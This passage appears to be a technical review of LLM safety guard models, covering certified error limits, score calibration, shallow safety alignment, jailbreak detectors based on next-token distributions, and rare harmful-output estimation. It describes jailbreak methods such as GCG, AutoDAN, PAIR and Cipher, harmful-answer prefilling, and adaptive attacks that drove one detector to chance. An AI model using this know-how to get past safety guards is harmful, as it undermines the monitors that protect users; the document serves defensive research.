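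A test result describes only the texts in the test, while a statistical guarantee gives an upper limit for the error rate on future texts from the same source. The simplest kind of guarantee uses labelled texts that were not used in training. If a guard is wrong on 15% of 1,000 such texts, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that its true error rate is below 15% + √(ln 20 ÷ 2,000) = 18.9%. The 95% means that limits calculated this way are too low for at most one in 20 random samples.

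Lamb and colleagues obtain a guarantee without setting any texts aside, which helps when labels are scarce. They adapt an existing guard to new data using very few adjustable numbers, then compress the change. In the smallest version, the change to Llama Guard 3 8B takes up 80 bits. Eighty bits can't store hundreds of labels, so a low error rate on the training texts is good evidence of a low error rate on new ones. The guarantee tightens as the number of bits per training text falls.

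The table shows the results for Qwen3Guard 8B. "Limit" is the certified upper limit, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Training texts | Error in test | Limit | Brier score in test | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 15.8% | 36.0% | 0.132 | 0.320 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 14.3% | 26.5% | 0.110 | 0.236 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 15.1% | 17.8% | 0.118 | 0.148 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2% | 16.9% | 0.131 | 0.138 |

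The limits are close to the measured values when there are hundreds of thousands of texts, but with only 792, the limit for the Brier score is worse than 0.25, the result of giving every text a score of 0.5. On BeaverTails, simple adaptations also had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than a standard fine-tuning method, although the certified limit for that method was 100%, so it guaranteed nothing about the method's errors.

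The Brier limit is a weak certificate for calibration, although Lamb and colleagues describe it as one. Since resolution can't exceed uncertainty, the calibration error is at most the whole Brier score. A limit of 0.138 therefore allows a typical gap of up to √0.138, or 37 percentage points, between a score and the actual frequency.

All these limits assume that future texts come from the same distribution as the certified sample. The protected model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the mix of user prompts must stay the same. Future texts can include jailbreaks if the sample contains them in the same proportion. If any of these conditions changes, the operator must compute a new guarantee from newly labelled texts.

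Operators can also get a guarantee for a guard that does not reveal its token probabilities. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) turn a general-purpose model into a guard by giving it a system prompt. In the simpler of their two methods, they generate 20 candidate prompts, count how many attacks each one misses on separate labelled data, and compute an upper limit for its true miss rate. They discard every prompt whose limit exceeds the operator's target, and from the rest choose the one that lets through the most harmless inputs. The limits are higher than they would be for a single prompt, because a prompt chosen from 20 may have done well by luck. The second method also uses the results to write better prompts.

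With OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini and a target of at most 20% missed attacks, the second method produced a guard that missed 14% of the instructions hidden in documents and let through 85% of harmless inputs. With a target of 10%, it missed 1% and let through 78%. Every certified prompt met its target on the test data. The guarantee has a confidence level of 90% and does not cover attackers who adapt to the guard. When Jawad and colleagues tested the strictest version against attackers with up to 100 attempts per request, it missed at most 7%, though the method does not guarantee this limit.

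### What does a calibrated score mean?

A score is calibrated for a particular mix of harmful and harmless texts. About half of the texts in Hu's benchmark are harmful. Suppose a guard is calibrated on this benchmark, and an operator uses it on traffic of which only 7% is harmful. Suppose also that the harmful and harmless texts are otherwise like those in the benchmark. In the benchmark, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a text is harmful are 9 to 1. In the operator's traffic, the odds are 9 × 7 ÷ 93, or about 0.68 to 1, so only about 40% of the texts with this score are harmful.

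A score is also calibrated to particular labels. Hu kept the labels of each source, so "harmful" means an immoral action in one part of the benchmark and an offensive remark in another. In one source, people had rated toxicity from 1 to 5, and Hu left out every text rated 3. A score near 0.5 would be most appropriate for these texts, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a guard handles them well.

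A score can also be calibrated to something other than a human label. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 possible continuations of a response and calibrates its score to the share that another model classifies as unsafe. A calibrated score of 0.9 then means that the other model would classify about 90% of the response's possible continuations as unsafe.

These probabilities don't measure the amount of harm. A mild insult that all annotators call toxic should score close to 1, while the correct score for an ambiguous question about a pathogen may be only 0.3. The question could still be the greater risk, because expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, and the score includes only the probability.

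A guard's scores can also be calibrated without being based on good reasons. If 90% of the texts that contain the word "bomb" are labeled "unsafe", a guard that gives all of them a score of 0.9 because of that word is perfectly calibrated on them.

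## What do a model's first words reveal about the risk of its answer?

A guard model classifies the text it receives. The protected model's own next-token distribution shows how likely that model was to refuse or comply before it wrote anything. Detectors that use this distribution focus on the first few tokens of the reply, because standard safety training changes the model's output probabilities mainly there.

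### Why safety training mainly changes the first tokens

Refusals tend to open in the same few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports how two chat models replied to 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the chat version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

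A refusal opening is almost enough to make a model safe without safety training. Qi and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. When the models wrote the whole reply, Llama 2 gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma to 85.4%. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that a text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

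To see whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum of p(token) × log(p(token) ÷ q(token)) over the whole vocabulary

Here p is the safety-trained model's distribution and q is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that at the first position the trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, while the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence is then 1.34. If at a later position the trained model gives two words probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and the base model gives them 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.02.

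The base model and the trained model read the same harmful answers, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5. Their predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the trained model continues it much as the base model would. As Qi and colleagues supplied more tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%.

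Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training has this effect even though its examples contain complete refusals. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example pushes up the logit of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.2 at the start of a refusal, 1 − p is 0.8. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is already clear, 1 − p is only 0.05.

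Their theorem covers the ideal case, in which p approaches 1 at late positions. In their measurements on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, p rose sharply after the first positions but apparently levelled off at around 0.5. Later tokens should therefore contribute less to training than the first ones, but more than the theorem implies. Lyu and colleagues also found that a reply can turn harmful even after it opens with a long refusal.

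### Does this still hold for newer models?

Training can also affect tokens well past the start of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression across three models was 9.0 with a staged training method and 3.3 with a standard one. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts but low on general ones.

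*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. In the design it proposes, the model writes an assessment and then a decision token before it answers. The divergence spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision token, so a detector that reads only the first few tokens of such a model could miss most of the signal.

Reasoning models raise a similar problem because many start with "Okay" whether or not they later refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts. They trained a linear probe on the final-layer hidden state at the first thinking token to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. A classifier given only the text of that token performed close to chance.

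The next-token distribution can be highly informative about an answer's risk even when the visible first word is not. The complete distribution determines the final hidden state it is computed from, up to a linear map, so it contains everything a probe on that state can use.

Ri and colleagues also cut the models' thinking short at various points and sampled eight final responses from each point. After the first 20% of the thinking, the responses mostly agreed on whether to refuse. The average disagreement was below 0.2, on a scale where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means an even split. If the disagreement were the same for every prompt, 0.2 would mean that about 95% of the responses to each prompt matched on whether to refuse.

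### Detecting jailbreaks from the shape of the distribution

Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, detect jailbreaks without looking at which tokens are likely:

1. Record the protected model's next-token distribution at the first five positions of the reply.
2. At each position, keep the 50 highest probabilities, drop the tokens they belong to, and take negative logarithms.
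3. Give the resulting 250 numbers to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples.

The method needs no second language model and no extra run of the original model, but it takes more than one step because the fifth distribution depends on the four tokens before it.

This detector uses only the shape of the first-token probability distribution, so it can't distinguish a reply that starts with "I" at 0.95 from one that starts with "Sure" at 0.95 if the remaining probabilities also match. Candogan and colleagues found that for harmless prompts, one or two first tokens usually had most of the probability. For successful jailbreaks, more tokens were plausible and the entropy was higher.

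The detector was trained and tested on jailbreaks that Llama Guard had classified as successful against the model in question, and on harmless prompts consisting of general instructions and factual questions. GCG attacks append a string of characters found by a search program, AutoDAN attacks evolve readable text around the request, and PAIR and PAP attacks use a language model to rewrite the request. The training sets were small. The one for Llama 2 had 200 jailbreaks and 400 harmless prompts. For the OpenAI models, which returned only the top five probabilities, the detector used 25 positions instead of five.

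| Protected model | Jailbreaks in the test | Detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1,100 | 99.8% | 0.04% |
| Vicuna 13B | 875 | 93.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 94.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 250 | 87.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 85.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 91.2% | 13.3% |

Vicuna is an early open chat model that usually resists jailbreaks less well than Llama 2. The detector's false-positive rate on Vicuna would be a serious problem in practice. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the detector would catch about 94 of them and raise nearly 11,800 false alarms.

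Further tests on Vicuna suggest that the detector learns patterns specific to particular attacks. Trained only on GCG, it caught 98% of GCG attacks, 5% of PAIR attacks and no AutoDAN attacks. Trained only on AutoDAN, it caught 98.5% of AutoDAN attacks but no GCG attacks. But when trained only on PAIR, it also caught 84% of attacks from PAP, a similar method.

The detector also made errors on harmless prompts of an unfamiliar kind. It flagged 67.6% of coding prompts on Vicuna, but only 0.2% on Llama 2. Adding 200 coding prompts and 200 reasoning questions to the training data reduced the Vicuna figure to 8.6%. An unusual distribution may therefore mean only that the prompt is unlike the training examples.

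The tests contain no plainly harmful requests that the model refuses. A high detection rate shows that the detector can recognise successful jailbreaks of familiar types, which is a narrower task than estimating how risky a reply is. Without the tokens, the detector also has no direct evidence of what kind of harm the reply involves.

### Detecting jailbreaks from the first token's confidence

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) use only the probability of the most likely first token. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), flags a prompt if this probability is below a threshold. The reasoning is that a jailbreak makes the model less certain of its first token, either because following the instruction conflicts with refusing it or because the input is unfamiliar.

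To widen the gap, FJD puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the prompt and divides all the logits by a temperature. The instruction tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. Temperature scaling doesn't change how texts rank when a guard chooses between two labels, but it can reverse the ranking when there are three or more tokens. In one of the paper's examples, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the order reverses, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.58.

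The table shows the results for AutoDAN and Cipher, an attack that encodes the conversation. The AUROC columns compare the full method to confidence adjusted only by temperature scaling. Guanaco is another early open chat model.

| Model | AutoDAN: AUROC, alone / full | AutoDAN: detected | AutoDAN: false positives | Cipher: AUROC, alone / full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 / 0.958 | 93.3% | 12.9% | 0.964 / 0.990 |
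| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 / 0.921 | 95.8% | 9.7% | 0.984 / 0.991 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 / 0.796 | 67.7% | 22.6% | 0.797 / 0.863 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 / 0.937 | 95.4% | 12.1% | 0.303 / 0.888 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 / 0.895 | 81.7% | 19.2% | 0.491 / 0.830 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 / 0.747 | 86.8% | 44.1% | 0.472 / 0.822 |

The AUROC of 0.047 for Vicuna 13B means that confidence was higher for the jailbreak than for the harmless prompt in about 95% of pairs. This fits how AutoDAN works. It searches for text that makes a compliant opening likely, and on a weakly protected model it can produce "Sure" with very high confidence. Flagging high confidence instead of low would raise the AUROC to 0.953, slightly better than the full method.

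However, an operator can't simply reverse the rule, because whether high or low confidence is the warning sign depends on the attack. On Vicuna 7B, it is high confidence for AutoDAN and low confidence for Cipher. The support vector machine used by Candogan and colleagues learns the direction from examples, so it avoids this problem for attacks in its training data.

The added instruction corrects the direction in these tests and barely slows the model. Llama 2 took 396 seconds to process a set of harmless prompts with FJD and 394 without it. Chen and colleagues improved the results further by learning the instruction from examples of GCG and AutoDAN. On Vicuna 7B, this raised the AUROC to 0.997 for AutoDAN and to 0.931 for Cipher, which was not in the training data. But when an attacker knew the original method and optimised against it, the AUROC on Vicuna 7B fell to 0.476, about chance level.

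### ProbGuard: risk as the share of unsafe continuations

Both detectors estimate whether a prompt is a jailbreak. ProbGuard, the guard by Huang and colleagues, instead estimates the probability that the reply will turn out unsafe. After the protected model has written k tokens, the risk is

C = P(the complete response is unsafe | the prompt and the first k tokens)

Suppose a reply to a question about locks begins "A pin tumbler lock works by". Some continuations explain the mechanism, and others give instructions for breaking into a house. If the model has a 25% chance of writing an unsafe continuation, the risk is 0.25, even though the words so far are harmless.

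ProbGuard learns to predict this risk from examples made as follows:

1. Give the protected model a prompt and let it write the first 5 to 15 tokens of a reply.
2. Sample 16 continuations from that point, each up to 512 tokens long.
3. Let a judge model classify each complete response as safe or unsafe.
4. Use the unsafe share, such as 4 out of 16, as the training target.

Training used 3,000 harmful prompts from three public collections. Huang and colleagues trained their own judge, CalibEval, because commercial models would have been slow and expensive. On 1,000 responses, CalibEval matched the dataset's labels 94.3% of the time. It misclassified 5.8% of the safe responses as unsafe, compared with 41.4% for GPT-5.

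ProbGuard's input retains information about which tokens were likely. At each position, it takes the 50 most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It then averages the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

z = sum of p(token) × embedding(token)

If "I" had the embedding (1, 0) and "Sure" had (0, 1), probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 would give a weighted average of (0.7, 0.3). Swapping the probabilities would give (0.3, 0.7). The average therefore distinguishes a likely refusal from a likely "Sure", which the 250 numbers in single-pass detection can't do. ProbGuard also converts each token to text and looks it up in its own vocabulary, so the same guard can work with protected models that have different vocabularies.

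A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B takes the user's prompt followed by these averages and outputs a risk score, so the score doesn't come from the first words alone. Huang and colleagues compared several forms of input, but none contained only the prompt, so it is unclear how much the first words add.

ProbGuard was compared with 13 other methods on three protected models and three datasets. After ten tokens, it had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations and the lowest ECE in eight. The exception was Llama 3 on the S-Eval dataset, where ShieldHead, a classifier attached to the protected model's last layer, had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.099 for ProbGuard. On average, ProbGuard's Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best other method, and its ECE was 71.9% lower.

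The jailbreak tests used six attacks and 100 harmful prompts from each of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Without a guard, the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 53.8% of the time on AdvBench and 37.8% on HarmBench. When ProbGuard could stop the reply after ten tokens, the rates fell to 0.8% and 0.7%. With Llama Guard 3, they were 3.7% and 1.2%. With the smallest ProbGuard, which has 0.6 billion parameters, the rate was 2.8% on both.

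Huang and colleagues do not report how often ProbGuard stops replies to harmless prompts. This makes the jailbreak result hard to interpret, because jailbreaks would succeed 0% of the time against a guard that stopped every reply. They chose each guard's threshold to maximise F1 on separate data, which makes it unlikely that ProbGuard stopped every reply but doesn't show how many harmless replies it stopped.

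### How much do the probabilities add?

ProbGuard's central claim is that the distribution contains information about risk that the chosen tokens lack. Its ablation (a test that removes one part of a system) gives only modest support for this claim. One version received the tokens the protected model chose, without the probabilities of the alternatives. The table compares this version with the full version and three rivals on PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the three datasets. Each cell gives the Brier score, then the ECE.

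| Guard | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.4007 / 0.4199 | 0.3774 / 0.3771 | 0.3670 / 0.4218 |
| ShieldHead | 0.3420 / 0.5392 | 0.0881 / 0.1271 | 0.1003 / 0.2415 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 0.1151 / 0.0979 | 0.1919 / 0.1802 | 0.0101 / 0.0088 |
| ProbGuard, chosen tokens only | 0.0159 / 0.0179 | 0.0286 / 0.0409 | 0.0055 / 0.0058 |
| ProbGuard | 0.0141 / 0.0249 | 0.0227 / 0.0275 | 0.0043 / 0.0070 |

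Adding the probabilities lowers the Brier score by 11% to 22%. It improves the ECE on Llama 3 but worsens it on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2. ProbGuard keeps most of its lead over its rivals without the probabilities. The version that uses only the chosen tokens achieves 98% of the improvement in Brier score over the best rival on Qwen3-8B, 91% on Llama 3 and 79% on Gemma 2.

Much of ProbGuard's lead probably comes from its training target. It was trained to predict the quantity that the test measures, while most guard models are trained to judge the text they are given. Llama Guard 3 may be correct to label the harmless opening about a lock "safe", but the comparison counts that label as an error if most continuations are unsafe. An existing guard fine-tuned on the same targets would be a fairer comparison, and the version with chosen tokens comes close to that.

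A third version used the protected model's hidden states and did much worse, with a Brier score of 0.0886 on Qwen3-8B. Unlike ProbGuard, it also didn't transfer to the other two models. If the hidden states came from the final layer, they contained at least as much information as the distributions computed from them, so the worse score would reflect how the classifier used them.

These scores can't be compared with the Brier scores of ordinary guards, because their target is a share between 0 and 1 rather than a safe or unsafe label. A perfect prediction of the share would score 0, even when the reply could turn out safe or unsafe.

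### What 16 samples can't measure

The unsafe share of 16 continuations is itself only an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√(C × (1 − C) ÷ 16)

| True risk C | Standard error | Chance that no sample is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 18.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 85.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 98.4% |

When the true risk is one half, estimates of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common. When the true risk is one in a thousand, the estimate is almost always 0, and any other estimate is at least 0.0625, which is more than 60 times too high.

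Huang and colleagues compared estimates from 16 samples with estimates from 128 for Qwen3-8B. The two typically differed by 0.07, and 3.6% of the replies switched between safe and unsafe. Squaring 0.07 gives about 0.005, so random error in the targets may account for roughly a third of ProbGuard's Brier score of 0.0141 on that model.

Training can average out some of this error. If ProbGuard trains on many similar replies with a risk of 0.01, about one target in seven will be above 0, and the best prediction for the group is still 0.01. But more samples can't correct the judge's errors. If CalibEval labels 5.8% of safe responses unsafe, a true risk of 0.001 will be estimated at about 0.06. ProbGuard's targets can therefore separate likely harm from unlikely harm, but not a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

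That difference matters when a model receives many messages. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion a day, so a harmful response with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

### Estimating rare outputs

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much risk can be missed by checking only a single response. They gave five chat models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, they first recorded the response produced by choosing the most likely token at each step, then sampled 10,000 random responses. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

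| Model | Most likely tokens | 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these cases could be mistakes by the judge model. If it mislabeled one in 10,000 safe responses as harmful, about 63% of perfectly safe requests would appear in the last column. The lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that its error rate is lower than that on their responses, but the rarest cases are the least certain.

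Drawing 10,000 responses to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful responses more often, sample from this version, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × p(response) ÷ q(response)

Here p is the response's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it once in 10. Each appearance is weighted by p/q, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001. The average over all tries is then 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's risk, and the altered model gives the response often enough to measure.

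The correction works badly if the two versions differ too much, because a few heavily weighted responses then dominate the average. One remedy is to generate the first tokens with the altered version and the rest with the original, which makes sense if safety training mainly affects the opening. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's parameters, and the tests did not include reasoning models.

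Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not alter the model. They start many responses at once and pause them at intervals. At each pause they group similar partial responses, copy those in rare groups and drop some in common ones. Each response has a weight, and copying a response divides its weight among the copies so that every group keeps its total weight.

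Suppose 98 of 100 partial responses look ordinary and 2 look likely to become harmful. Each starts with a weight of 0.01. After the pause, there are 50 of each kind. Each ordinary response now has a weight of 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0196, and each risky one has a weight of 0.02 ÷ 50 = 0.0004. If 5 of the risky responses become harmful and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated risk is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

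Ideally, the method would group partial responses by their probability of eventually becoming harmful, which is what ProbGuard predicts. Since that probability is unknown, the method groups them at first by the model's internal representations and later by a harm score for the text so far. In a test on a small story-writing model, using the harm score throughout gave an average estimate about 50% too high. The best combinations of the two were within 5%, which suggests that the model's early internal state contained evidence of risk that was not yet visible in the text.

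Those averages cover 40 runs, and single runs were much less reliable. The true risk was about 1.2 in 100,000, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, even with 14,336 samples per run. Direct sampling would need about twice as many samples for the same precision. Operators can also reuse the new method's samples if they change their definition of harm, which is an advantage over importance sampling. In another test, when the definition became broader, the new method's estimates were off by 1% to 14%, while estimates from two methods that sample from a modified distribution were off by about 60%.

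All these estimates concern one prompt at a time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tests ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model produce a particular output, when the model always picks its most likely token. It used small models and eight kinds of input, including English and Spanish text. In one model, the best importance-sampling method had an average error score of 2.2, compared with 6.5 for a constant guess. In another, the scores were 3.2 and 6.9.

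A later comparison, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found that searching for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often turns up none, so the estimated probability drops to zero. The paper also describes splitting a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If one input in ten reaches a first score level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and one in ten of those triggers the output, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Each step only requires finding a one-in-ten event.

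Operators may care most about the riskiest prompt they will receive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts that prompt's risk from the ten riskiest prompts in a test set. The method assumes that the logarithm of the highest risk follows a power law as the number of prompts grows. For example, if the highest risk is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in a thousand among 10,000, the logarithm has halved. Among a million prompts, the logarithm would halve again, which gives a risk of about 3%. Because the forecast depends on only ten prompts, a different test set can change it considerably.

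Angell and colleagues use a simpler calculation for the same purpose. If F is the share of prompts with a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a risk above that level is 1 − Fⁿ. Even if 99.9% of prompts have a risk below 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 has a risk above 0.1.

Such forecasts are useful only if the test prompts include different wordings. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request in 25 ways that weren't meant to deceive the protected model, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated risk was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording.

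## What happens when the classifier reasons before its verdict?

Some guard models, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard and GuardReasoner, write a chain of thought before they output a verdict. GuardReasoner, an open model from 2025, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning before its labels. Developers hope the reasoning makes the verdict more accurate and shows a reader how the guard reached it. The reasoning also changes what the probability of the verdict token means.

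### A probability that depends on one chain

A guard that answers immediately gives p(unsafe | X), the probability of "unsafe" given the text X. A guard that first writes a chain r gives p(unsafe | X, r), which also depends on that particular chain. If the software picks tokens at random, a second run may produce a different chain and a different probability. The overall probability is an average over all possible chains, weighted by how likely the guard is to write each one:

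P(unsafe | X) = sum of p(r | X) × p(unsafe | X, r) over all chains r

An operator can't list every chain but can sample some, much as ProbGuard's developers sampled continuations of a reply. Suppose that 15 of 20 sampled chains end with a probability of 0.999 for "unsafe", and the other 5 end with 0.001. The average is about 0.75. A single run would have given either 0.999 or 0.001, and the operator couldn't have told from it that the verdict varies from run to run. The average is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.1, and it takes 20 times as much computation as a single run.

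The single scores are so extreme because the chain of reasoning usually states its conclusion before the verdict. After "this request therefore seeks to cause harm", "unsafe" is almost the only plausible verdict, even if that conclusion is wrong. The verdict token's probability then mainly measures how well the verdict fits the chain.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tracked this change by stopping the reasoning after each token, adding the fixed beginning of the answer, and reading the label probabilities. For one harmless prompt, the probability that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave "unsafe" rose from 9% at first to 99% by the end of the chain. Averaged over many harmless texts that the models wrongly flagged, this probability also rose steadily. Part of this rise is a selection effect, because texts chosen for ending with a high score will tend to have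 started lower. But selection alone doesn't explain why the wrong verdicts ended up with probabilities close to 100%.

### Saturated scores

Saturated scores are so close to 0 or 1 that they no longer rank texts. This matters most when an operator can tolerate very few false alarms. Suppose a guard judges 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe texts, and gives a score of almost 1 to 800 of the unsafe texts and 100 of the safe ones. At a threshold of 0.5, its recall is 80% and its false-positive rate is 10%. To reduce the false-positive rate to 1%, the operator can flag at most 10 safe texts. If all 900 high scores are identical, any threshold that meets this limit flags nothing. If the scores differ by tiny random amounts, a threshold that flags 10 safe texts will flag only about 80 unsafe ones, so recall falls to about 8%.

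Chegini and colleagues found a similar drop in a Llama 3 8B model that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's training data. With reasoning and a threshold of 0.5, it had an average recall of 76.9% and a false-positive rate of 15.3% on nine safety benchmarks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Ranking the flagged texts at random would have given a recall of about 5% with reasoning, so the saturated scores were still somewhat useful for ranking.

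Reasoning also lowered recall for QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, from 30.6% to 16.8% at a 1% false-positive rate. Recall was even lower when the model was asked to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, at 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Chegini and colleagues suspect that the stated numbers are too coarse for a strict threshold.

Temperature scaling can't restore the lost recall, but telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts. Averaging the scores from runs with and without reasoning also worked well, but the published results are for detecting hallucinations, not unsafe text.

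### How often does another chain change the verdict?

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner that also judges images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were saturated at 0 or 1. The model kept only about 10% of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Na ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. If the scores were also in this format, rounding may have caused some of the ties, and recording log-odds instead might preserve more of the ranking.

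Na compared this guard with ResponseGuard, a new guard that doesn't reason. ResponseGuard combines the request, the response and any image into a single list of numbers. It measures how similar this list is to two learned reference lists for safe content and four for harmful content, and turns the difference into a probability. The developers of both guards used the same collection of 123,093 examples, but Na removed the written reasoning.

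| | GuardReasoner-VL 3B | ResponseGuard 2B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, harmful responses | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| F1, harmful prompts | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| Tokens written per verdict | about 238 | 0 |
| Time per verdict | 10.1 seconds | 0.07 seconds |

ResponseGuard's scores had an expected calibration error of only 4.3%. It is also fast enough to check a response after every sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful responses before they were complete, but also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones.

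To see whether the reasoning mattered, Na sampled five chains of reasoning for each input. Two chains for the same input led to different verdicts for 2.5% of text inputs and 7.8% of inputs with images. Longer chains were no more accurate than shorter ones (correlation −0.03). Na concludes that the reasoning may be largely post hoc, meaning it justifies a verdict the model would have reached anyway.

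At these rates, averaging over chains would seldom produce a more graded score. If a text's chains split three to one, as in the example with 20 chains, two random chains disagree 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time. Even if all the disagreement came from such texts, they would be only about 7% of the text inputs. For most of the others, the average would be as close to 0 or 1 as a single score.

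However, a low rate of disagreement does not prove that the reasoning is post hoc. A person who adds 27 and 48 on paper gets 75 every time, but the written steps produce the answer. Resampling only compares chains with one another, so to find out whether the chain affects the verdict, a researcher would need to compare verdicts with and without it, or edit the chain and see whether the verdict changes accordingly.

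Na tested only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks. The two guards also have different underlying models and training methods, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Without a figure for ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate, it is unclear how much better its smoother scores perform there.

### Does reasoning make the verdict more accurate?

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), an earlier text-only study, makes a cleaner comparison. It trained the same models on GuardReasoner's 127,465 examples, once with the written reasoning and once with only the labels. Llama 3.2 1B had an average F1 of 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without it. T5, an older and smaller model, had 72.97% with reasoning and 80.02% without it.

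Na also trained LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter model that reads the whole text at once and has a separate output layer for the labels. Its F1 was 82.90%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, its recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. LeanGuard is built on a different, newer model, so this gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

Two more tests support the idea that the reasoning guard's verdict is largely settled early. Na sampled several chains, and the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the chain. The probe's average confidence that a text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the chain and at the end. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so this result doesn't show that the verdict would be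 the same without the chain.

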